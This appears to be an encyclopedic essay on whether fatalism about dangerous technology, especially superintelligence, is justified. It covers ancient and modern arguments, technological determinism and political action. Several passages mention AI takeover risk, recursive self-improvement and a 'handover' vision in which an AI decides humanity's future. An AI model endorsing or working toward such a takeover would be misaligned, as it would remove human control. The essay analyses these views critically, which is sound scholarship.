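# Fatalism and political agency: can collective action and state policy change the course of dangerous technology?

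## What do fatalism and political agency mean when the danger comes from technology?

Fatalism about technology is the view that a dangerous invention will arrive and have its effects whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent or steer it is pointless. Its critics usually appeal to political agency, people's ability to change an outcome by acting together through movements, elections, laws, treaties or state power. The argument is much older than computers. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that people have also called the printing press and the motor car unstoppable.

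In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (20 November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it is going to happen. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which build better ones still, until their abilities far exceed those of humans. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Smith writes that halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but that only a complete halt would prevent it. He thinks a sufficiently frightened world could slow AI progress, but he does not believe it could stop it completely.

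Two days later Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published a long statement on the same subject, though not in answer to Smith. He wrote that superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work) "is arriving". But TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang did not suggest that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Fithian's own proposal to stop training new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

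These three people disagree about more than one question, and most of the rest of this section is an attempt to separate those questions.

### Fatalism and its neighbours

In everyday speech, a fatalist is someone who has stopped resisting what is coming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually mean the stronger view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. The philosopher Edward Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records another use of the word, for the view that human choice and action have no influence on future events, and remarks that this is barely coherent on its face. Fatalism about technology is close to the view Craig describes, but narrower. A fatalist about superintelligence claims only that nothing anyone does will affect what happens with it, and so can consistently look both ways before crossing the road.

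Pessimism is often mistaken for fatalism. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the world will do better, but thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. His forecast is grim but not fatalist, because the risk he estimates depends on what people do.

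A forecast like that contains a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened without the action or policy. Suppose a town puts traffic lights at a bad junction and crashes there fall from six a year to two. If a new bypass opened in the same month and took away half the traffic, crashes might have fallen to three anyway, in which case the lights would have prevented one crash a year rather than four. Nobody can observe the town without its lights, so the figure of three has to be estimated, for example from similar junctions that got no lights. Any claim that a treaty or a protest "worked", or that it changed nothing, needs a similar estimate.

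The technology researcher danah boyd (2024) argues in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* that new technologies make some futures more likely and others less likely, and that laws do the same. On this view, political agency comes in degrees, and people can influence the future without controlling it. A law that cuts the risk of a disaster from one in two to one in three makes a difference, even though nobody will be able to identify afterwards a disaster it prevented.

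Agency here has to be political because many of these outcomes are beyond any one person's control. Groups, however, face collective action problems, where everyone would gain if all acted but each has a reason to leave the acting to others. For example, twenty households might share a private lane full of potholes. Full repair costs £2,000 and is worth £300 to each household, so if everyone pays £100, each comes out £200 ahead. But one household's £100 pays for only a twentieth of the repair, which is worth £15 to that household. Whatever the neighbours do, it is £85 better off not paying. If all twenty reason this way, the potholes stay. A residents' association that can bind its members to a fee gets the lane repaired without anyone having to become more generous.

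A technology is transformative when it changes how a whole society works, fights and governs itself, on roughly the scale of industrialisation. A risk is catastrophic when the harm would be so large or lasting that a society could not recover from it in the ordinary way. A technology can be transformative without being catastrophic, and people disagree about which outcomes count as catastrophic. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a vision common in San Francisco, called "handover", in which humanity survives in comfort and an AI system decides its future. Some of the people she met consider this a good outcome, but she thinks it is closer to a dystopia.

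### Five claims that people run together

People who say that nothing can be done about AI may be making any of five claims.

- The logical claim is that the future is already fixed: a philosophy lecturer at the University of Notre Dame asks students how anyone could have a genuine choice about an action if it is true now that they will perform it.
- The technological claim is that technology follows its own course: Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that AI agents able to replace human labour entirely "will inevitably be created".
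- The competitive claim is that rivals must race, because whoever holds back only loses the lead: the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993, in a passage that Smith quotes, that forbidding such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
- The institutional claim is that governments and their agencies are too slow or too weak: Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports, that regulating models case by case is doomed to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become.
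- The individual claim is that one person's effort is a drop in the ocean: the satirist behind *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*, a reply to Wang, knows of no "mechanism by which I can instruct Meta to knock it off".

In practice, people make these claims together. Barnett and colleagues combine the technological claim with the individual one when they say that the technology is inevitable and that a company like theirs can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. The satirist makes the competitive claim by joking that none of the laboratories can stop because each is worried about what the others are doing, and a few lines later complains of having no say.

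These claims are still logically separate, and they differ in scope. The logical claim, if it holds, applies to everyday choices as much as to superintelligence. The competitive claim applies only where there are rivals, and it leaves room for an agreement between them that each could verify. Someone who thinks such an agreement is possible in principle may still doubt that any government could negotiate it in time, and would then be making the institutional claim. The individual claim could be true of every voter even though the electorate as a whole decides the matter, much as the households on the lane can mend it together but not alone.

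A person can hold one of the five without being a fatalist. Westover and Sheffield complained that the proposal they were criticising would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", which reads more like a case for a stricter measure than for giving up. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who said that getting companies and countries to slow the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But countries did sign those treaties, and people often go from "harder" to "impossible" without giving the further argument that step needs.

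Different evidence also bears on each claim. The logical claim is a matter for philosophers. The technological claim depends on how inventions have come about, and the competitive claim depends on what rivals stand to gain and what they can find out about each other. The institutional and individual claims depend on political evidence about what governments have achieved, how fast they did it, and whether voters and protesters contributed.

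### Whether, when, in what order and in what form

Calling a technology "inevitable" also leaves unclear what exactly must happen. The weakest claim is that someone, somewhere, will eventually invent it. A single success would make that claim true, even if nearly everything people care about were still undecided.

It leaves the date open. Smith is not a fatalist about the date, because by his own figures, a slowdown could gain between two and five years. He calls that gain "small potatoes". His case therefore rests partly on a judgement about how much a few years matter, which someone could dispute while accepting all his dates.

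The value of extra years depends largely on what arrives first. Five more years could matter a great deal if safeguards that would have come after the dangerous system come before it, but they matter little if the world spends them waiting. Christiano argues on roughly this ground for slowing down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more later. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, defends the general idea as differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Smith thinks that, at least in the explosive scenario, research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, would fall behind as soon as progress turned sudden, however much time it had been given beforehand. He and Christiano therefore disagree less about whether delay is possible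 than about whether it can change the order in which safeguards and dangerous systems arrive.

A person can be fatalistic about whether a technology will be developed without being fatalistic about the form it takes. Barnett and colleagues reject the idea that developers can choose between agents that take over whole jobs and tools that assist the people who do them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees with them about this, though he agrees with the fatalists about a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but insists that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology and how societies govern it.

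Who controls the technology is a separate question. Fithian said his plan would take power away from industry leaders, which he saw as an advantage. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, considers control the whole issue. She denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who would wield the software.

The last question is how widely people use a technology once it exists. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which for about fifteen years seemed an unavoidable part of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health began to accumulate, and school districts across the United States started to ban phones. The technology still exists, but the districts changed where and when children could use it, which may be most of what a school can decide.

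Smith and Wang may disagree less than they first appear to, because they address different questions. Smith writes about whether an explosion comes. Wang, who expects superintelligence soon, is mostly concerned with what form it takes and whether people keep control. He objects to what he calls the industry's "default path" and to a future in which people give up control.

### Determinism in opposed camps

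According to boyd, fatalism appears on both sides of the AI debate. Enthusiasts say a technology will connect the world, critics say it will destroy democracy, and both treat the outcome as settled once the technology exists. She adds that people tend to call only the enthusiasts determinists.

The closest comparison is *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which examines one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear that AI could end humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critical scholars, who put present harms such as surveillance and bias first. The paper compares the future each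 text describes, the groups and values it favours, the role it gives science, and how much room it leaves for human agency.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR have similar views of agency. In all three, they argue, the future follows a fixed course unless somebody makes the radical intervention that the camp prefers. MIRI expects AI development to end in human disempowerment or extinction. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but holds that prosperity comes only from free markets and innovation. DAIR expects AI to reproduce existing inequality because the institutions that fund and build it are unequal.

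Oldenburg and Papyshev give too little weight to the word "unless". They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", but the same MIRI text calls for a global "off switch" and for international coordination to halt or strictly limit development, which would make little sense if nothing could help. DAIR likewise wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. A forecast of disaster unless people act is conditional, and it becomes fatalistic only if someone drops the condition. Oldenburg and Papyshev do show, more narrowly but still usefully, that each camp treats the default course as nearly certain and recognises only a few actors as able to alter it: governments acting together for MIRI, entrepreneurs for Andreessen, and organised communities for DAIR. Their sample is small, with one text per camp, and they call the result a snapshot.

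Governments use the same language. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The four governments concluded that the state must lead. Believing that a technology is unstoppable evidently does not always make governments passive, and can lead them to spend heavily on it.

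The plainest example of unconditional fatalism comes from inside the AI industry. An engineer at a large AI laboratory told Teslo that humanity would end up under the rule of an AI once superintelligence existed, "which we cannot stop at this point". Eisikovits warns that companies have an obvious interest in making their product look inevitable, and James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of pushing that story along with the claim that only they can keep everyone safe. The warning is fair, but having an interest in a belief does not make it false or insincere. The engineer told Teslo that he would have preferred a different outcome, and she believed him.

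## If the future is already fixed, is action pointless?

Of the five fatalist claims, the logical one has its classic form in the Idle Argument, which concerns a sick person wondering whether to send for a doctor. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), sets it out like this:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
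3. Either your recovery or your failure to recover is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero explains that the argument got its name because anyone who followed it would do nothing in life. He adds that it works just as well without the word "fate". The statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity, and the rest of the argument stays the same. This version is harder to dismiss, because someone who doesn't believe in destiny may still think that every statement is either true or false.

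Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything is fated but rejected the conclusion that action is pointless. By Cicero's account, he held that some events are fated only together with other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he needs an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to call the doctor and to recover because of it. The first premise, that he will recover whether or not he calls, is then false.

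Chrysippus allowed that other facts are "simple", meaning that they hold whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example inapt, because the exact time of Socrates' death depended on what he did. A better example would have been that Socrates would die some day. Calling an outcome "fated" therefore doesn't settle whether it depends on what people do. To tell, we have to know how the outcome comes about.

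Other ancient philosophers denied that a statement about the future can be true only if the event is inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Aristotle is usually read as denying that statements such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" are true or false in advance. Carneades, a sceptic of Plato's Academy, accepted that they can be true in advance but denied that their truth causes anything. If a man gets treatment for cancer and dies of something else decades later, anyone who predicted that cancer would not kill him was right because the treatment worked.

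### Dummett's air raid

The philosopher Michael Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, examined a version that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. People said that a bomb either had your number on it or did not, so there was no point in going to the shelter. Dummett breaks the reasoning into steps:

1. Either you are going to be killed in this raid or you are not.
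2. If you are going to be killed, you will be killed whatever precautions you take.
3. If you are not going to be killed, you will not be killed whatever precautions you neglect.
4. So if you are going to be killed, your precautions will be ineffective.
5. And if you are not going to be killed, your precautions will have been superfluous.
6. Either way, precautions are pointless.

Dummett does not think Aristotle's reply to the fatalist, as usually understood, is enough. Even if "you will be killed" is neither true nor false until the raid is over, the fatalist can start instead from "this statement is either going to become true or going to become false", and the remaining steps follow as before.

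Instead he grants the first four steps and rejects the fifth, because of how the argument uses the word "if". Logicians often use "if A, then B" in a thin sense, on which it is false only when A is true and B is false. In that sense, step 3 is trivially correct. But a thin conditional is also true whenever its first half is false. Suppose Ann goes to the shelter and survives. "If Ann does not shelter, she will live" is then true in the thin sense, because she does shelter. "If Ann does not shelter, she will die" is true for the same reason. The first statement therefore cannot show that the shelter was unnecessary, because it is compatible with the second, which is what we would expect if the shelter saved her.

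In ordinary speech, "if" usually means more than that. Someone who tells Ann that she would have lived even in the street is describing what would have happened if she had stayed there. Read this way, the conditional in step 3 fails. Ann's survival may depend on where she is, so the fact that she will survive doesn't imply that she would survive outside. The philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano explains this in his teaching notes on fatalism using "closest worlds". We consider the situation most like the actual one except that Ann stays outside, and ask whether she lives in it. The fatalist's true premise therefore doesn't support the conclusion, and the stronger premise that would support it isn't generally true.

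Philosophers agree more widely that the argument fails than on where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Chrysippus's reply sufficient even for versions that leave out fate, but adds that it is not at all clear where those versions go wrong. Dummett preferred to work with the thin "if" because the stronger sense is notoriously hard to define.

### Settled fates and unequal risks

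Suppose 200 people are caught in a raid and draw lots for 100 places in a shelter.

| | Died | Survived | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who sheltered | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 100 who did not | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Imagine also that a book written before the raid correctly listed whether each of the 200 people would live or die. The book doesn't change the table. Places in the shelter were assigned by lot, so the two groups were alike to begin with. About 30 of the people in the shelter would therefore have died outside, and the shelter saved about 25 of them.

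The fatalist considers only people whom precautions fail and people who did not need them. Assuming the shelter endangered nobody, five of the hundred people inside would have died whether or not they sheltered, and about 70 would have lived either way. The fatalist is right that sheltering made no difference to these roughly 75 people, but the argument leaves out the other 25 or so, who survived because they sheltered. Since nobody could tell beforehand which group they belonged to, everyone had a good reason to want a place.

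Assigning people by lot also matters. If they had chosen for themselves, and those who sheltered had also lived further from the docks, some of the difference might have come from where they lived rather than from the shelter.

The same table can describe a policy. Suppose 100 river towns build a flood barrier and 100 similar towns do not, and over the next 50 years 5 of the towns with a barrier and 30 of those without one suffer a ruinous flood. A council deciding whether to build faces a risk of 5% with the barrier and 30% without it. If a flood would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £50 million with the barrier and £300 million without, so building is worthwhile at any price below £250 million. This calculation is the same even if the river's whole future is already settled.

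The council will probably get little thanks for building the barrier. Of the 95 towns that build and stay dry, about 70 would have stayed dry anyway. A critic in one of them who calls the barrier a waste fifty years later has roughly a three in four chance of being right about that town. Building was still a good decision, because the council had to choose before anyone could know whether the town would need the barrier.

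A precaution can also be worth taking without being certain to work. Dummett imagines a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt. Dummett argues that the chief needs only grounds for thinking that the men are more likely to be brave when he dances.

### Determinism without futility

Chrysippus was a determinist but not a fatalist, though many people would say that determinism implies fatalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that earlier conditions together with the laws of nature determine everything that happens. What people do is part of those conditions, so it helps determine what happens later. Similarly, the temperature of a room this evening may already be determined, but the room will be warm because a thermostat switches on the heating. Without the thermostat, the room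 would get cold. A fatalist would have to hold that the room will be just as warm either way, and determinism doesn't support that.

Epicurus thought determinism would make deliberation futile, so he supposed that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause. Carneades rejected the Idle Argument but offered one he thought was better. He argued that if a chain of earlier causes produces everything, then nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Modern incompatibilists also hold that determinism would rule out free will. They may be right, in which case the people who went to the shelter could not have chosen otherwise and perhaps deserve no praise for prudence, but its walls would still have protected them.

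Some of the disagreement is over what "fatalism" means. If it means powerlessness to do otherwise, an incompatibilist can say that determinism implies it. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) objects to reference works that confuse fatalism with determinism and then treat the Idle Argument as a refutation of it. That complaint is fair if the term is used in the philosophers' sense. But someone deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs to know whether the flood will come whatever the town does. Powerlessness to choose otherwise does not settle that, because a council that could not have voted differently may still have kept the water out by voting for the barrier.

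A harder problem is whether fatalism makes it irrational to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia grants that it might, even though the Idle Argument fails to show this. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) goes further and argues that one ancient version of the argument succeeds against the Stoics, while conceding that many of Alexander's other objections fail. A patient who believes that her decision is already fated might wonder why she should bother to make it. The Stoic can answer that her thinking is one of the causes of the decision. This explains how deliberation can work, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to start.

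### When action really is futile

Sometimes, of course, nothing can be done. Aristotle gives mathematical truths, the motions of the heavens and the past as things that nobody deliberates about. What they have in common can be put exactly. Let C be the catastrophe, and let P(C | A) be the probability of C if people take course of action A. Trying to prevent C is futile when

P(C | A) = P(C | B)

for every pair of courses A and B that are open to them. In the table this would mean the same death rate in both rows.

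The condition is hard to meet because the probability of the outcome has to be the same under every available action. A catastrophe with a 95% chance of happening does not meet it if some action would lower the chance to 90%. The failure of one policy does not show that the condition is met, because another policy might still change the probability. The condition can also become true over time. A patient may be curable in March but incurable by June. The point of no return is the moment between those dates after which no available action can prevent the outcome.

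Whether the condition holds in a given case is an empirical question. One cannot answer it with the Idle Argument, because the same reasoning applies to an effective drug and a useless one. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. A fatalist about a particular catastrophe therefore needs evidence about its causes and the available ways of interfering with them.

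### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy nevertheless recommends treating catastrophe as destiny in the hope of averting it. He calls this "enlightened doomsaying" and developed it in a 2002 book that appeared in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). His starting point, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, is that people can know something with certainty and still be unable to believe it. His example is global warming, which scientists had made known more than a quarter of a century earlier to little effect. He says defenders of the precautionary principle mistakenly suppose that people fail to act on a threat because they do not know enough about it.

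In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores summarises Dupuy's argument that people ordinarily picture time as a branching tree, see that some branches avoid the catastrophe, and so feel no absolute urgency about acting now. Dupuy proposes picturing time as a loop instead. We would imagine ourselves after the disaster, regard it as something that has happened, and look back from there at the present.

His model is a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have. They ask when it happened, and he answers "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

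The carpenter's words contain the paradox. Dupuy argues that the prophecy moves people to act only if they accept the disaster as part of a fixed future. But if it moves them enough, the disaster does not happen, the prophecy turns out to be false, and the prophet suffers for having succeeded. Dupuy defends such alarmists by quoting the philosopher Hans Jonas: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

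Dupuy explains that an ordinary warning avoids the paradox. A traffic report warns drivers of a jam partly so that they will avoid it. It predicts what will happen if nobody changes route, so it was not mistaken if the jam then clears. This explanation is unavailable on the looped picture, where an event that is in neither the past nor the future is impossible. A prevented catastrophe could therefore never have happened, and there was nothing to prevent. Dupuy accepts this consequence. He answers that tragedy has always presented events as both accidental and inevitable. Oedipus meets his father at the crossroads by chance, yet afterwards the killing seems bound to have occurred.

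This describes a familiar feeling well, but it does not remove the difficulty. Dummett, writing before Dupuy's book and on another subject, argued that nobody can consistently predict that an event will not occur and also believe they can bring it about. The same reasoning applies to preventing an event that one is certain will occur. A person who was certain the flood would come whatever anyone did would meet the condition for futility and have no reason to pick up a hammer. The carpenter does pick one up, so he must have heard Noah's prophecy as a warning.

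Chrysippus would have had less trouble with the story. The flood may be a simple fact, fixed whatever the citizens do, since an ark does not stop the rain. But their drowning is fated only together with their failure to build one, so a person can be certain the flood will come without believing that the citizens will die. That belief would give Dupuy much of what he wants from doomsaying, above all the vividness of a disaster that people already regard as real, without a new theory of time.

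The method also suits some disasters better than others. Dupuy's later essay *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022) suggests that we may have most to fear from a long downward spiral, in which people adjust to ever worse misery and oppression, rather than from one great catastrophe. Noah could mourn in advance because the flood had a date, but a gradual decline has no "day after" from which people could look back.

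## Does technology follow a course that no one can change?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society does more to adapt to technology than to direct it. Unlike the Idle Argument, it is a claim about causes, so historical evidence can count for or against it.

The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) is the classic modern defence of the view that technology follows a course no one can change. It begins with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner read Marx as claiming both that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each imposes a certain kind of society on its users.

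He believed that there is a fixed order, at least for the technology of production in societies that want to develop it. Several people often make the same invention at about the same time. Most advances are small steps, and nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He explained these patterns by two constraints. People cannot build what they do not yet understand, or what they lack the skill and equipment to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine well enough, but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. A steam industry had to wait for machine tools, better metalworking, and enough capital to support specialised firms.

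Heilbroner was more careful about the second claim. A factory needs workers who arrive at set hours and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries under a different political system, so Heilbroner suggested that Marx should have written "industrial manager". He expected computers to produce technicians and bureaucrats, but said nobody could tell whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. So even his defence of determinism doesn't claim that technology decides who holds power.

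Heilbroner also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets had begun to spread inventions without anyone deciding that they should, and the public bodies that might guide technology were still rudimentary. He expected it to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. This view gives fatalism little support, because it implies that stronger institutions could make determinism less true.

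### What simultaneous invention proves

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible, and they cite two cases. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical device. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. Robert Merton later argued that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

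These cases show that no single inventor was indispensable. Without Bell, Americans would probably have had the telephone at about the same time. This supports the claim about individuals, that one person's refusal changes little, since an engineer who declines to build a dangerous system can expect someone else to build it.

The coincidence of 1876 is much weaker evidence against political action. Bell and Gray lived under the same patent law, and both had been working for a telegraph industry that would pay well for a way to send several messages down one wire. Removing Bell would have left those conditions in place. A law or a cut in funding can change them for every inventor at once, and the coincidence doesn't show what would have happened if they had changed.

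Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out inventions that people could have made but did not. A simple model shows how much this omission matters. Suppose that once an invention becomes feasible, inventors independently make it once per decade on average. The chance that nobody makes it within the first decade is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If a government halves the number of people working on the problem, the rate falls to once every twenty years.

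| Outcome in the first decade | Full effort | Half effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the invention | 37% | 61% |
| One inventor makes it | 37% | 30% |
| Two or more make it | 26% | 9% |

With full effort, about 42% of the inventions that appear in the decade (26 out of every 63) have more than one inventor. A historian would find many simultaneous inventions, even though more than a third of the feasible inventions had not been made. After fifty years, the chance that an invention has still not been made falls below 1%. Frequent multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that people will make an invention eventually, but halving the effort still doubles the average wait from ten years to twenty.

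The delay would be smaller in a crowded field. If ten inventors per decade come up with the idea, the average wait is one year, and halving the effort adds only one more year. AI may be closer to this case. Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia to estimate that there was first enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But the field became crowded partly because of choices people made. Drago points out that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have earned the company more, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

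### Eventually, if research continues

In his technological completion conjecture, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively stop.

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as the ability to fly, and does not specify which machines will provide them. Its condition, that development does not effectively cease, is easy to satisfy. It would still hold under a ban on one line of research, so anyone who accepts the conjecture should expect such a ban to delay an important capability but not prevent it forever. The condition could fail if, for instance, a catastrophe destroyed the societies that do research or a lasting worldwide authority stopped them from doing it.

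But the conjecture leaves open when technologies are developed, in what order, and how widely they are used, so a person could fully accept it and still support every safety law under discussion.

### From invention to use

Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but nobody built a steam-mill from it. Heilbroner noted that making a steam engine as an expensive toy is different from making one that produces power cheaply. A lack of the skills to make the cheaper kind may be enough to explain why nobody built the mill.

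Interchangeable parts are a better test, because the people who first had them also had much of the necessary skill, yet the discovery did not determine when or where people would use it. In 1785 the French gunsmith Honoré Blanc showed Thomas Jefferson musket locks that he could assemble from parts picked at random. Engineers in England later introduced the system independently. It did not take hold in either country, which Heilbroner attributes to a lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America mainly because the government supported it, and because labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Even there, armourers did not make fully interchangeable guns until the 1820s, about forty years after Blanc's demonstration.

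Later events favour the determinists. In the 1850s the British government bought American machinery to make rifles this way at its own factory in Enfield. Britain could neglect the method while its rivals neglected it too, but this became less attractive once another country had made it work.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this kind of pressure in 2015. Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" dismissively, but Dafoe treated it as a family of claims and asked under what conditions each might be true. Some of these claims stress how far technology escapes human control, and others how strongly it shapes society. He called his own mechanism military-economic adaptationism. In his theory, societies that decline a useful technology lose wealth or military strength relative to those that adopt it. In time they copy their rivals, fall under their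 control or lose most of their influence, even if nobody intends this.

Dafoe regards this as a special case of a broader process, in which some ways of combining technology and social life spread and others die out. Where competition between societies is weak, other factors can determine which combinations spread, including the preferences of particular groups. This leaves room for the opposing school, the constructivists, who study how people choose between possible designs.

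Whether individuals can change the course of technology depends most on the scale considered. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. A great deal may have depended on his decision. Over centuries and across many countries, individual decisions like his tend to cancel out, while the advantage of better weapons or cheaper goods persists. Both descriptions can be correct. But if Petrov's decision had led to a nuclear war, later events would not have cancelled it out, so a theory of long-run averages is a poor guide to disasters from which societies might not recover.

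The size of the advantage and how quickly it builds up also matter. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one declines a technology that would have raised its annual growth from 2% to 4%. Its rival's economy would be about 10% larger after five years and about twice as large after 35, so the country that declined would have decades to reconsider. If the technology raised growth to 20%, the rival's economy would be more than twice as large within five years.

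The mechanism also works only if rivals adopt the technology and gain by it. If every serious competitor accepts the same limit, nobody falls behind by respecting it. Whether competitors can reach such a bargain is a question for game theory. Competition does not reward a technology that ruins its users. If a dangerous system destroyed only the countries that built it, Dafoe's mechanism would favour the countries that refused to build it, and if it destroyed everyone, no country would gain an advantage.

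### The stream and the ship's captain

Barnett and colleagues combine these ideas in their essay on AI. They are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, aims to replace all human workers with AI. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in an order they did not choose.
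2. Societies that have never met develop much the same technologies, which suggests that most problems have only one efficient solution.
3. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and nothing else will do instead, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers has such advantages over AI that assists them.

They conclude that full automation of the economy is inevitable and that efforts to stop it can only delay it. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", rather than to the ship's captain people like to imagine.

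The first premise draws on the "tech tree", a chart of which inventions unlock which others. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* traces the idea to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*, and to the video game that made it popular. A game's designer decides what is on its tree, but nature determines many of the dependencies between real inventions. For example, nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. The critics mostly accept that such dependencies exist.

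To support the second premise, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519. Their societies had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues also list the concept of zero, but this is a weak example because Europeans had learned it from Indian and Arab mathematicians. Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. Mesoamerican people put wheels on toys but built no carts, and the Maya laid a paved road more than sixty miles long without using wheeled vehicles on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows and that the Incas had llamas, though the llamas are the weaker point because they were in South America.

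A determinist can reply that Mexico did eventually adopt wheeled transport. Drago calls this defence unfalsifiable because "eventually" sets no deadline. He is right about that, though Dafoe's mechanism gives the determinist a more specific answer, which is that an invader brought wheeled transport to Mexico. Even so, the Aztecs' history is hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the prerequisites are in place.

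The same technology can also have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but the method transformed Europe far more quickly. A Chinese printer needed thousands of characters, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters.

Barnett and colleagues support the third premise with examples of failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years as the software spread online. They argue that restrictions appeared to work in other cases because the technology offered little advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas,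 and human cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone an edge.

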